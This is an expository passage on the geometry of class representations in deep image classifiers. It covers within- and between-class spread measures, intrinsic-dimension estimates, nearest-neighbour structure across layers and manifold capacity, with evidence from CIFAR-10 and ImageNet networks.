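# Why deep image classifiers map images of the same class together: geometric explanations and the evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

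## How to measure whether a network groups images by class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The most successful ones since about 2012 have been deep neural networks. Engineers show such a network many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, instead of writing rules for recognising a cat.

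A network turns each image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Two photographs of cats may differ greatly pixel by pixel, but a well-trained network gives them similar vectors and gives trucks different ones. If training continues long enough, the vectors of a class can converge almost to a single point, a state researchers call neural collapse. We need to measure how strongly a network groups images by class before we can explain why it does.

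### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a vector made up of the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The network passes this vector through a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. Most layers work in two steps. The first is linear and computes each output number as a weighted sum of input numbers, plus a constant. The second is usually a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, Torralba, Isola and Freeman describe how the linear step stretches and squashes the cloud of data points, and the rectifier then moves every point with a negative coordinate onto the edge of the positive region.

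In a convolutional layer, each weighted sum covers only a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch, so weights that detect vertical edges detect them anywhere in the image. AlexNet, the network from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every output depends on every input. Its input has 150,528 numbers. The eight layers produce vectors of 290,400, 186,624, 64,896, 64,896, 43,264, 4,096, 4,096 and finally 1,000 numbers, one for each class.

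The last layer of a deep image classifier is a linear classifier. It computes one score per class from the vector it receives, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The earlier layers produce that vector, which is called the last-layer features. Training adjusts the weights of all layers together, in small steps that reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels.

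Most of the measurements come from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, and each image is a vector of 3,072 numbers.

ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10, and papers on this topic normally use the name for the subset from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, and another 50 per class for validation. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. The images vary in size, so researchers rescale and crop them. AlexNet's 224 × 224 pixel crops contain 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.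 The labels of the 2012 test images are not public, so researchers usually use the validation images as unseen data.

### Spread within classes and spread between them

Let K be the number of classes, n the number of training images in each class and L the number of layers. Layer 0 is the raw image and layer L is the final linear classifier, so the last-layer features are the output of layer L − 1. ImageNet's classes differ in size, but Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) made them equal in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* by keeping 600 images of each.

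Now pick a layer and pass all the training images through the network up to that point. Write h_{k,i} for the features of image i of class k. The class mean μ_k is the average of the n feature vectors of class k, and the overall mean μ_G is the average of the K class means. Two matrices describe the spread:

Σ_W = average over all images of (h_{k,i} − μ_k)(h_{k,i} − μ_k)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ

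Each diagonal entry of Σ_W is the average squared distance, along one coordinate, between an image's features and its class mean. The other entries are the covariances between coordinates, which show which ones vary together. Σ_B describes the spread of the class means around the overall mean in the same way. The two matrices add up to the total covariance of the features, so all the spread in a layer is either within classes or between them.

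*A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2023) compares the within-class covariance Σ_W with the between-class covariance Σ_B using the separation fuzziness, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺). Lower fuzziness means better-separated classes. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse because K class means spread out around their common centre in at most K − 1 directions. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, that is at most 999 directions out of 4,096. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B along those directions and ignores the others. The fuzziness is therefore found by dividing the within-class variance by the between-class variance along each main direction in which the class means spread out, then adding up the results.

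The Fisher ratio reverses the division, using Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B, so a higher value means better-separated classes. The trace of this matrix is the average squared distance of the class means from the centre, after a rescaling that makes the average within-class variance 1 in every direction. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) divide this trace by K. They report a value of 6.7 for the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, on which a linear classifier gets 60.5% of images wrong. For MNIST, a dataset of centred handwritten digits, the value is 19 and the error is 7.4%.

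### A worked example

Suppose a layer outputs one number per image. It maps the two images in class A to 1 and 3, and the two in class B to 7 and 9.

The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. Every image lies at distance 1 from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 1. Both class means lie at distance 3 from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is 9. The fuzziness is their ratio, 1/9.

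Suppose the next layer halves every deviation from the class means, moving class A to 1.5 and 2.5 and class B to 7.5 and 8.5. The within-class variance drops to 1/4, the between-class variance stays at 9, and the fuzziness is 1/36. A layer can also reach 1/36 without shrinking the deviations, by moving class B to 13 and 15. The means are then 2 and 14, the within-class variance is 1, and the between-class variance is 36.

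If the layer doubles every coordinate instead, the images land at 2, 6, 14 and 18. The within-class variance is now 4 and the between-class variance 36, so the fuzziness is still 1/9. The doubling shouldn't affect the measure, because the next layer could undo it by halving its weights. What matters is how spread out each class is relative to the distance between classes. Shrinking all the features by the same factor therefore doesn't group the images, and a network can separate the classes better even while the spread within each one grows.

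### The same name for different numbers

With more than one coordinate, the choice of measure starts to matter. Give the four images a second coordinate, so that class A lies at (1, 3) and (3, −3) and class B at (7, 3) and (9, −3). The class means are (2, 0) and (8, 0), which differ only in the first coordinate. The second adds a within-class variance of 9 and no separation at all. Published definitions give these four points quite different values:

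| Measure | Where it appears | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) | He and Su | 1/9 |
| The same, divided by K | Papyan and colleagues | 1/18 |
| Divided by K and by the number of coordinates | *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* | 1/36 |
| Divided by K, with sums in place of averages | *Imbalance Trouble* | 1/9 |
| Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) | Tirer and colleagues | 10/9 |

Some of these differences are harmless because they only multiply the result by a known factor. Dividing by K gives roughly an average per direction, which makes results for ten classes easier to compare with results for a thousand. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) also divides by the number of coordinates because its networks have last layers of different widths. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) uses sums for the two matrices, which multiplies the result by n when the classes are the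 same size. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, n is 5,000.

The ratio of traces in the last row is not proportional to fuzziness. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) chose it in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* because it is easier to handle in proofs and because it reaches zero only if Σ_W is zero. Fuzziness can reach zero even when a class is still widely spread in directions along which the class means do not differ.

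This happens in real networks, at least in part. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under three training schedules. Fuzziness fell in all of them, but the ratio of traces showed no consistent trend. They also split the within-class variance of a larger network, ResNet-50, into two parts during training on ImageNet. The part along the directions of the class means fell steadily, while the part outside those directions kept rising. A falling curve therefore does not always mean that the class is shrinking to a point, so it helps to check which quantity the curve shows.

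Xu and Liu point out that some invertible linear maps change fuzziness. In their example, a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height, raises it from 1 to 2, although a linear classifier could undo the shear and do exactly as well as before. Fuzziness is also numerically unstable because it divides by between-class variances that can be very small. In their ResNet-50, the smallest one used in the calculation was about 0.002, and dividing by it can produce a term that dominates the total. They propose an index that divides by the total covariance instead. Invertible linear maps don't change this index, and it can be calculated directly from the lowest squared error that a linear classifier can reach on the features.

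Papers still use different measures. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) uses fuzziness divided by K. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, uses the ratio of traces and, for most ReLU networks, counts a value below 0.01 as collapse. That threshold doesn't apply to fuzziness divided by K. Raw values can safely be compared within one paper, but often not between papers.

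### Probes, nearest means and class manifolds

The Fisher ratio depends only on the means and covariances of the classes, so a higher ratio does not always mean a lower classification error. Zarka and colleagues tested a linear classifier on different transforms of CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 34.8% on a transform with a Fisher ratio of 13, but 27.7% on another with a ratio of 12.

A linear probe measures classification errors directly. It is a new linear classifier trained to predict the labels from the features of a single layer while the network stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A probe on the input pixels had a validation error of 0.99, hardly better than guessing among 1,000 classes, while a probe on the last block of layers had an error of 0.31.

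Later layers improve the form of the information about the image, so that classes that were mixed together become separable by flat boundaries. They cannot add information, because their only input is the output of earlier layers. Early layers can have millions of coordinates, and a probe with that many inputs can memorise its training images. Alain and Bengio therefore reduced the number of coordinates before training their probes, and they recommend judging probes on held-out images.

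The nearest-class-mean rule is a cruder test that assigns an image to the class whose mean is closest to the image's features. In the one-coordinate example, a new image at 4.5 is 2.5 away from the mean of A and 3.5 away from the mean of B, so it goes to A. The rule fits nothing except the class means, and it can fail where a probe succeeds. Suppose class A lies at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and class B at (4, 1) and (14, 1). A horizontal line at height 1/2 separates the classes. But their means are (5, 0) and (9, 1), so A's point at (10, 0) is closer to the mean of B and is misclassified. Fuzziness is also poor here, at about 5.5, while the Fisher ratio is unbounded because neither class has any spread in height. With several coordinates, the Fisher ratio is therefore not simply one divided by the fuzziness.

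Success with the nearest-class-mean rule is evidence that the classes have a simpler geometry than separability alone requires. Papyan and colleagues computed the class means from training images and tracked how often the rule's predictions on test images differed from the network's. The share of differing predictions tended towards zero as training proceeded.

None of these measures describes the shape of a class. A ring and a filled disc, for example, can have the same mean and covariance. To study shape, researchers use the class manifold, the set of feature vectors that all possible images of one class occupy at a given layer. This concept is based on the manifold hypothesis, the conjecture that natural data fill only a low-dimensional part of the space they lie in. A picture of a dog can change as the dog turns, the light fades or the camera moves. Each change traces a path through pixel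 space, and there are far fewer such changes than pixels. The intrinsic dimension of a class manifold is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally.

In pixel space, the images of one class form a long, winding set. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" finds, for each of several test images, the training images with the closest features in AlexNet's last hidden layer. The matches are generally not close in pixels, and the matching dogs and elephants appear in a variety of poses. Distances in the last hidden layer therefore reflect the kind of object better than pixel distances do.

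### Two questions to keep apart

Every quantity above depends on which images it is computed on. When these are the training images, the quantity bears on why training images of the same class come together. Training pushed the network's scores towards these images' labels, so the explanation can come from the loss, the layers and the way training adjusts the weights.

The second question is why the network also groups unseen images by class. A new photograph of a cat had no part in training, and nothing forced its features to land near the mean of the training cats. Alain and Bengio note that very large models can fit even random labels on ImageNet. Such a network sorts its training images by their assigned labels, but the way it sorts them is useless for new images. An explanation of why training pulls each class's features together would apply to that network too, so explaining accuracy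 on new images also requires something about the images themselves or about which of the many possible sortings training finds.

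## How the shape of a class changes from the first layer to the last

A layer of a deep network can have hundreds of thousands of coordinates, so researchers can't see the shape of a class manifold directly. Instead, they take a sample of images and compute numbers such as the average distance between two images of a class or the number of directions in which the class spreads. Four sets of measurements from 2017 to 2020 track such numbers through whole networks. They are still the foundational evidence on how the shape of a class changes between the pixels and the last layer, although later work has changed how one of them is interpreted. Most of them use training images, so they mainly describe how a network arranges images it has already learned from.

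### Distances within a class on CIFAR-10

Successive layers are easier to compare if they all have the same width. *Building a Regular Decision Boundary with Deep Networks* (Oyallon, 2017) therefore uses an unusually plain network for CIFAR-10. It has 13 convolutional layers, each with the same number of channels and followed by a rectifier. (A channel is the map of numbers that one set of shared weights produces as it slides over the image.) The network then averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages to a linear classifier. With 512 channels per layer, it labels 95.4% of the test images correctly. Oyallon used only 32 channels for the geometric measurements, to save computing time, and accuracy fell to 88.0%.

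At every depth, Oyallon averaged each channel over the whole image, which turns an image into a vector of 32 numbers and reduces differences caused only by an object's position. Oyallon then gave each CIFAR-10 test image the class of the training image with the closest vector. The accuracy of this nearest-neighbour rule rose almost linearly with depth and came close to that of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries. The nearest-neighbour rule has no weights to train, so its rising accuracy shows that, with each layer, images with similar vectors became slightly more likely to share a class.

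Oyallon also counted the training images whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class. These images lie where two classes meet. A majority vote among more neighbours classifies some of them correctly, but others stay misclassified however many neighbours are included. Fewer images stayed misclassified in deeper layers. The count also settled after fewer neighbours in those layers, so the border between classes had become simpler.

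The spread within each class changed less regularly. Oyallon ran a principal component analysis on the training images of one class at a time. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variance generally shrank with depth, but some successive layers gave almost identical results. In the layers before the last, the variance also decreased only slowly across the 20 weakest of the 32 directions. The last layer concentrated the variance in a few directions, partly because the linear classifier that follows it computes only ten scores.

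The average distance between images of the same class, taken over all 5,000 × 5,000 pairs, also fell overall, but not at every layer. Oyallon first standardised the features at each depth so that a change of scale alone would not count as contraction. But Oyallon warns that the choice of normalisation can drastically change the result, and that averaging over positions can hide a contraction.

Neither measure explains why the nearest-neighbour rule becomes steadily more accurate from layer to layer. Oyallon thought the local intrinsic dimension of the classes would be the right quantity to estimate, but had too few images in each neighbourhood to estimate it.

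### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It relies on how volume grows with distance. On a line, you have to double the radius around a point to double the expected number of other points inside it. In ten dimensions, an increase of about 7% is enough, because volume grows with the tenth power of the radius. In a high-dimensional set, the second neighbour is therefore hardly farther away than the first, and TwoNN estimates the dimension from the ratio of the two distances.

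Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours, and let d be the unknown dimension. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has a volume proportional to r₁ᵈ. The shell between the two neighbours has a volume proportional to r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ. If the density of points is constant in this small region, the two volumes are independent random draws from the same exponential distribution. The density sets the average size of both, so it cancels out of their ratio, which is (r₂/r₁)ᵈ − 1. The chance that this ratio of volumes exceeds a number x works out at 1/(1 + x). Writing μ for r₂/r₁ and F(μ) for the share of points whose ratio is at most μ, we get

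1 − F(μ) = μ⁻ᵈ, and so −log(1 − F(μ)) = d · log μ

The second equation describes a straight line through the origin with slope d. To use it on the features of a layer:

1. Find r₁ and r₂ for every image and compute μ.
2. Sort the N values of μ, and set F to i/N for the i-th smallest.
3. Drop the largest 10% of the values, because a few outliers can tilt the line.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, fit a line through the origin and read off its slope.

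Facco and colleagues tried this on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, and estimated its dimension as 2.01. The curvature didn't distort the estimate because two very close neighbours lie on an almost flat piece of the sheet. For a 14-dimensional cube, the estimate was 13.91. For a 20-dimensional set with many outliers, it was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the top 10%.

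The dimension is harder to estimate when it is high, because the estimate then depends on tiny differences between distances. The median ratio is 2 when d is 1, but 1.07 when d is 10 and 1.007 when d is 100. The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. In small random subsamples, the neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate was 2. In larger samples, the neighbours were so close that the noise counted as extra dimensions. They therefore recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes in which it stays constant.

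### The rise and fall of the estimate

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet. These were AlexNet, eight VGG networks, which stack many small convolutions, and five ResNets with up to 152 layers, which also have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of seven classes separately (koalas, butterflies and five breeds of dog), using 500 images from each, and averaged the results.

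In nearly all the networks, the estimate rose and then fell. For the VGGs and ResNets, it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network, and fell to about ten at the output. The curves for networks of very different depths were similar when plotted against relative depth. The rise was weaker in AlexNet. Ansuini and colleagues point out that ten is about the least one would expect at the output, because giving each of 1,000 classes a different code takes ten yes-or-no values (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

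All these estimated dimensions are far smaller than the number of coordinates in the layers. In a VGG-16 the team had adapted to 40 computer-rendered objects, a layer with about 100,000 coordinates had an estimated dimension of 19. The team treats estimates above about 20 as lower bounds because TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions in that range.

Points can have a low intrinsic dimension without lying in a flat subspace of that dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues generated random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real features. TwoNN estimated a dimension about a hundred times larger for these points, so the real features have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture. The team concluded that the features lie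 on curved surfaces, and that a network can make classes linearly separable without flattening them first.

Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 to a test accuracy of 87.6% and estimated the dimension of each class separately, using TwoNN and a second method that compares distances across the whole class with distances on a sphere of known dimension. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Across their networks and classes, each rectifier multiplied the estimated dimension by about 1.16, while the fall came mainly from the weights applied before the rectifier.

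### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Ansuini and colleagues described the rising part of the curve as an expansion of dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that an expansion of the true intrinsic dimension is impossible in such networks. Their argument uses Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Convolutions, rectifiers, pooling and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of a set, for example by spreading a line out into a sheet, so the true intrinsic dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

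The TwoNN estimate still rises. Schulte and Rügamer saw it rise in a ResNet-34 even when they estimated each class separately, so mixing the classes does not cause the rise. A bias that was the same in every layer would not explain it either, because the estimates would still rise and fall with the true values. Something else about the features must be changing.

The most likely explanation for the rise in estimated dimension near the input is that the early layers make the points' spread more even across directions. For example, if 100 points are scattered over a sheet 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours lie several units apart, nearly always along the length, so TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1. If a layer then divides the length by 1,000, the sheet becomes a square and the nearest neighbour can lie in any direction. The estimate rises to about 2, although the sheet had two dimensions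 before the change as well. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation for the early rise, but in its own experiments, which trained networks on artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

An earlier experiment by Ansuini and colleagues fits this account. They brightened each handwritten digit in MNIST by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, which stretches the whole dataset along one direction. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3, although an extra source of variation cannot lower the true dimension. When they trained a small network on the brightened digits, the estimate rose in the early layers, which had not happened with the original digits, and the network still classified about 98% of images correctly. Photographs also vary greatly in brightness and contrast, and these differences are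 of little use for identifying their class. If the early layers remove these differences, the remaining variation is more evenly spread across directions and the estimate goes up.

Schulte and Rügamer also computed an entropy from the variances along the principal components. This entropy is higher when the variance is spread over many directions than when a few directions hold most of it. It rose and fell through the layers much as the dimension estimate did, both in several convolutional networks and in language models. They propose that the well-known rise and fall in estimated dimension reflects how the variance is distributed.

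An earlier result from Ansuini and colleagues fits poorly with that proposal. They counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance in VGG-16, and the count changed across layers in much the same way in a trained and an untrained network. The TwoNN curve, however, was nearly flat in the untrained network and changed shape with training. The spread of variance may therefore be only part of the explanation. The late fall in dimension is at least compatible with the theorem, and the entropy falls in the same layers. The features of a class do end up varying in fewer directions, although the exact dimension remains uncertain.

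### Dimension in the last hidden layer and test error

The result that drew the most attention is that networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images. Ansuini and colleagues estimated this dimension for each of the 14 networks from about 2,000 training images of all classes. The values ran from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Their correlation with the top-5 error, the share of unseen images for which the correct class is not among the five highest scores, was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

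Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, separately estimated a dimension of 19 for the 512 features of a ResNet, which is in the same range. When they trained a second network to map the 512 features to 19 numbers, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. Most of the information about class therefore fits into 19 coordinates, and this conclusion does not depend on whether TwoNN is accurate.

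The link between dimension and test error is weaker than the correlation of 0.94 suggests, because that figure comes from only 14 networks in three families, which differ in depth, width and design as well as in dimension. To hold the design fixed, Ansuini and colleagues trained the same VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 50 times from different random starting weights. Across these 50 networks, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They attribute this to the small differences in accuracy among the networks, and conclude that the ImageNet result mostly reflects differences between architectures.

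The estimate depends heavily on how the classes lie relative to each other, as well as on the shape of each class. A sample of 2,000 images from 1,000 classes contains about two images per class, so an image's two nearest neighbours usually include at least one from a different class. A network could therefore have a low value because its classes are tight, or because related classes lie close together in an orderly way.

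### When neighbours begin to share a class on ImageNet

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) investigated at which layer images of the same class become neighbours. They passed 90,000 training images through a ResNet-152, 300 from each of 300 ImageNet classes. At a given layer, they found each image's 30 nearest neighbours and calculated the share that belonged to its class. If the images were arranged at random, this share would average about 0.003.

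On average, the share of an image's neighbours that came from its own class was still only 0.10 at layer 142, then jumped to 0.72 over the next ten or so layers. Some images changed earlier than others. At layer 151, some had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still had hardly any. Doimo and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten other networks, including VGGs, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, and report the same late jump.

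They also compared each image's neighbours in one layer with its neighbours in the next. From the first layers up to layer 142, an image kept about 95% of its neighbours at each step. In the middle of the network, half of an image's neighbours changed over 20 to 30 layers. Nearly half changed at layer 142 alone, and there was a second large change at layer 151.

Doimo and colleagues looked for peaks in the density of the features, without using the labels, to find out what groups exist before single classes appear. Their method estimates the density around each image from the distances to its neighbours. It marks an image as a peak if no neighbour has a higher density and the image is not a neighbour of a denser one. Every other image joins the group of the nearest denser image. The method merges two peaks if the dip between them is too shallow to be statistically reliable.

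| Layer of ResNet-152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Two large peaks, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | A single peak |
| 97 | Two large peaks, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 142 | The same two, holding 97% of the images |
| 145 to 148 | Smaller peaks for groups such as insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| 153 (output) | Peaks for single classes |

The network thus first loses the grouping by brightness, which is useless for classification, and then groups images by category, starting with broad categories and moving to narrower ones. Doimo and colleagues compared the groups with the true categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The index for the division into animals and artifacts reached only 0.22 by layer 142, so the two large groups were far from pure. It then fell to 0 as those groups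 broke up, while the index for the 300 individual classes rose from 0 to 0.55.

Traces of the broader groups remain at the output. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks in order of the density between them, they got a tree that separates mammals from other animals and places similar dog breeds next to each other. The training labels were 1,000 separate names and contained no such hierarchy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) repeats the same ResNet-152 analysis, so it is not an independent replication.

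In the single peak at layer 34, the images lie on something like a high-dimensional sphere. Very few are near the centre, and those few are near neighbours of almost all the others. One image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The images near the centre tend to be simple, such as a blob on a plain background.

The change looks more sudden on some datasets than on others. The appendix to *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* repeats the neighbour count for ResNet-152s trained on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the share of same-class neighbours started higher and rose more smoothly, which is consistent with Oyallon's nearly straight line. Doimo and colleagues suspect this is because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and no deep hierarchy of categories.

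How sudden the change looks also depends on the measure. With 300 neighbours instead of 30, the jump on ImageNet was no longer clear. The correlation between the overall arrangement of images in a layer and their arrangement at the output rose steadily from the early layers on. Alain and Bengio found that linear probes also improve gradually from layer to layer.

A gradual separation of the classes can suddenly change which images are nearest neighbours. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in one coordinate, and 100 other coordinates contain independent noise with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two images averages 200 if they share a class and 204 if they do not, with a standard deviation of about 28. A linear probe can separate the classes perfectly using the one useful coordinate, but an image's nearest neighbours are almost random with respect to class. If each further layer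 adds 2 to the difference between the classes, the gap in squared distance grows from 4 to 16, 36, 64 and 100. The gap is too small to affect the neighbours much in the first layers, but a few layers later it largely determines them. The jump after layer 142 therefore does not show that the 141 layers before it did little to separate the classes.

### How many classes a flat boundary can separate

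The last layer of a classifier has to separate the classes with flat boundaries, and none of the measurements so far directly shows how easy that is. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, developed a theory that does. According to the review *Neural population geometry* (2021), this theory extends an older one, about separating single points, to whole class manifolds.

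Suppose a layer has N features and P class manifolds, and a coin toss assigns each class to group A or group B. When N and P are large, a single flat boundary with all images of the A classes on one side and all images of the B classes on the other almost always exists up to a critical value of P/N, and almost never exists beyond it. This critical value is the manifold capacity, the number of classes per feature that a flat boundary can separate in this way.

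Two extreme cases show what determines the capacity. If every class has shrunk to a point, the capacity is 2, the highest possible value, and a layer with 4,096 features could handle about 8,200 classes. At the other extreme, each class extends without limit in D directions of its own. The boundary must run parallel to all of these directions, or it would cut through the class. Each class therefore removes D of the N directions in which the boundary could face, leaving N − PD. Projected onto the remaining directions, every class is a single point, so the rule for points gives P = 2(N − PD). Solving for P/N gives a capacity of 1/(D + 1/2). With D = 20, the 4,096 features can handle about 200 classes, and with D = 80, about 51.

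A real class is somewhere in between. Chung and colleagues measure it using anchor points. The best separating boundary depends on at most one point from each class, called its anchor point, which lies on the class manifold or in the region the manifold encloses. The anchor point moves when the other classes move or switch groups, so many different arrangements give a cloud of anchor points for each class. The manifold radius is the size of this cloud relative to the typical distance between class centres, and the manifold dimension is the number of directions over which the cloud spreads. High-dimensional manifolds have about the same capacity as balls with this radius and dimension.

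Manifold dimension is different from intrinsic dimension, which *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) treats as unimportant for linear classification. A curve that winds through 50 directions still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a flat boundary has to avoid it in all 50.

Chung and colleagues found that capacity drops smoothly from high to low as the manifolds grow, with the crossover at a radius proportional to 1/√D, where D is the manifold dimension. Quadrupling the dimension therefore halves the crossover radius. Correlations between the classes lower capacity further. If the centres of all the dog breeds lie close together, for instance, randomly splitting the breeds between the two groups leaves only narrow gaps for the boundary.

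Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, extended the theory to correlated classes and applied it to AlexNet and VGG-16. They repeated the measurement on five draws of 50 ImageNet classes each. They used two versions of each class, one with only the 10% of images with the highest scores and one with all of the roughly 1,000 images.

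On the high-scoring images in AlexNet, the manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. These manifolds are still large for their dimension, so the fall in dimension matters most for capacity. Cohen and colleagues identify it as the main source of the improvement in capacity. The correlations between classes also decreased.

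To judge the capacity, they compared it with that of random groups of images. For M unrelated points per group, the capacity is 2/M. With 1,000 images per group, this is 0.002, or about eight groups in a layer of 4,096 features. The capacity of the real classes was no higher than that of random groups at the pixels, but about ten times as high in the last layers. Most of the gain came late in the network. VGG-16, which classifies ImageNet more accurately than AlexNet, also ended with a higher capacity.

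Two control experiments show that the gain depends on both training and the real classes. In an AlexNet with random weights, capacity, radius and dimension barely improved from layer to layer. They also did not improve at any layer of the trained AlexNet when each group mixed images from different classes.

Cohen and colleagues also made classes out of single pictures, by shifting or slanting one image in many small steps. Capacity for these classes rose through the layers too, by a factor of almost 100 for the largest distortions. The manifold dimension of the shifted images dropped sharply right after the pixels, whereas the ImageNet classes improved mostly in the last layers. Networks seem to handle differences in position more easily than differences between one dog and another.

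For the ImageNet figures, choosing the images with the highest scores favours pictures that the network handles well, although the gain relative to random groups was even larger with all images included. According to "Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds", the manifold dimension of a cloud of points should grow with the logarithm of the number of points, so a value of 20 can be compared with values from other layers in the same experiment, but not with one from a larger sample. Capacity refers to random divisions of the classes into two groups, while the network learned to pick one class out of 1,000.

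### Late contraction and early expansion

Classes contract towards the end of the network in all four sets of measurements, which include a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 152-layer one on ImageNet, and measures based on distances, neighbours and flat boundaries. Training produces this contraction. Cohen and colleagues found almost none in an untrained AlexNet, and Ansuini and colleagues found that dimension stayed flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16. Recanatesi and colleagues also saw the estimated dimension in the final layers fall considerably during training. Correct labels seem to matter as well, since a network that Ansuini and colleagues trained on shuffled labels showed no late fall in dimension.

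In the early layers, however, Ansuini and colleagues and Recanatesi and colleagues both found that the estimated dimension rises, and Cohen and colleagues found that manifold dimension increases in some intermediate layers. This last finding is compatible with the theorem of Schulte and Rügamer, because a layer can spread a class over more directions without increasing its intrinsic dimension. Oyallon reported no such expansion, but had reduced every layer to 32 averages, so the measurements could not have shown a rise to 100 dimensions.

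Brightness probably explains part of the rise in dimension. In ResNet-152, the split into light and dark images disappears by layer 34, and Doimo and colleagues report that the dimension estimate peaks in the same part of the network. This would make sense if the early layers remove a few strong but irrelevant differences and leave many weaker ones. It would also explain why the estimate does not rise on plain MNIST digits, where such differences are small. The rise is apparently not necessary for every dataset.

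The evidence is less clear on how much of the expansion comes from training. In Ansuini and colleagues' VGG-16, the dimension curve was flat before training, but in Recanatesi and colleagues' untrained ResNet, the estimated dimension rose through almost the whole network. Training raised the ResNet's estimate slightly further in the early layers and lowered it in the late ones. In that ResNet, at least, most of the early expansion came from the architecture, and training mainly added the contraction at the end.

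## How a single layer can separate class means and shrink the spread around them

In the measurements so far, training produced most of the late contraction, but an untrained ResNet also changed the shape of its classes. A layer with random weights cannot treat images differently according to their labels, so starting with one helps show what training has to add.

### What an untrained layer does

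Take a fully connected ReLU layer with Gaussian random weights, no added constants and a very large number of outputs. Each output has its own random weight vector. It measures how far the input extends along that vector, and gives zero if the input points the other way. Now pass two inputs through the layer, at an angle θ to each other. An output is positive for both inputs only if its weight vector lies within 90° of each, and fewer weight vectors do so when the inputs are far apart. Averaging over all possible weight vectors gives the angle θ′ between the two feature vectors:

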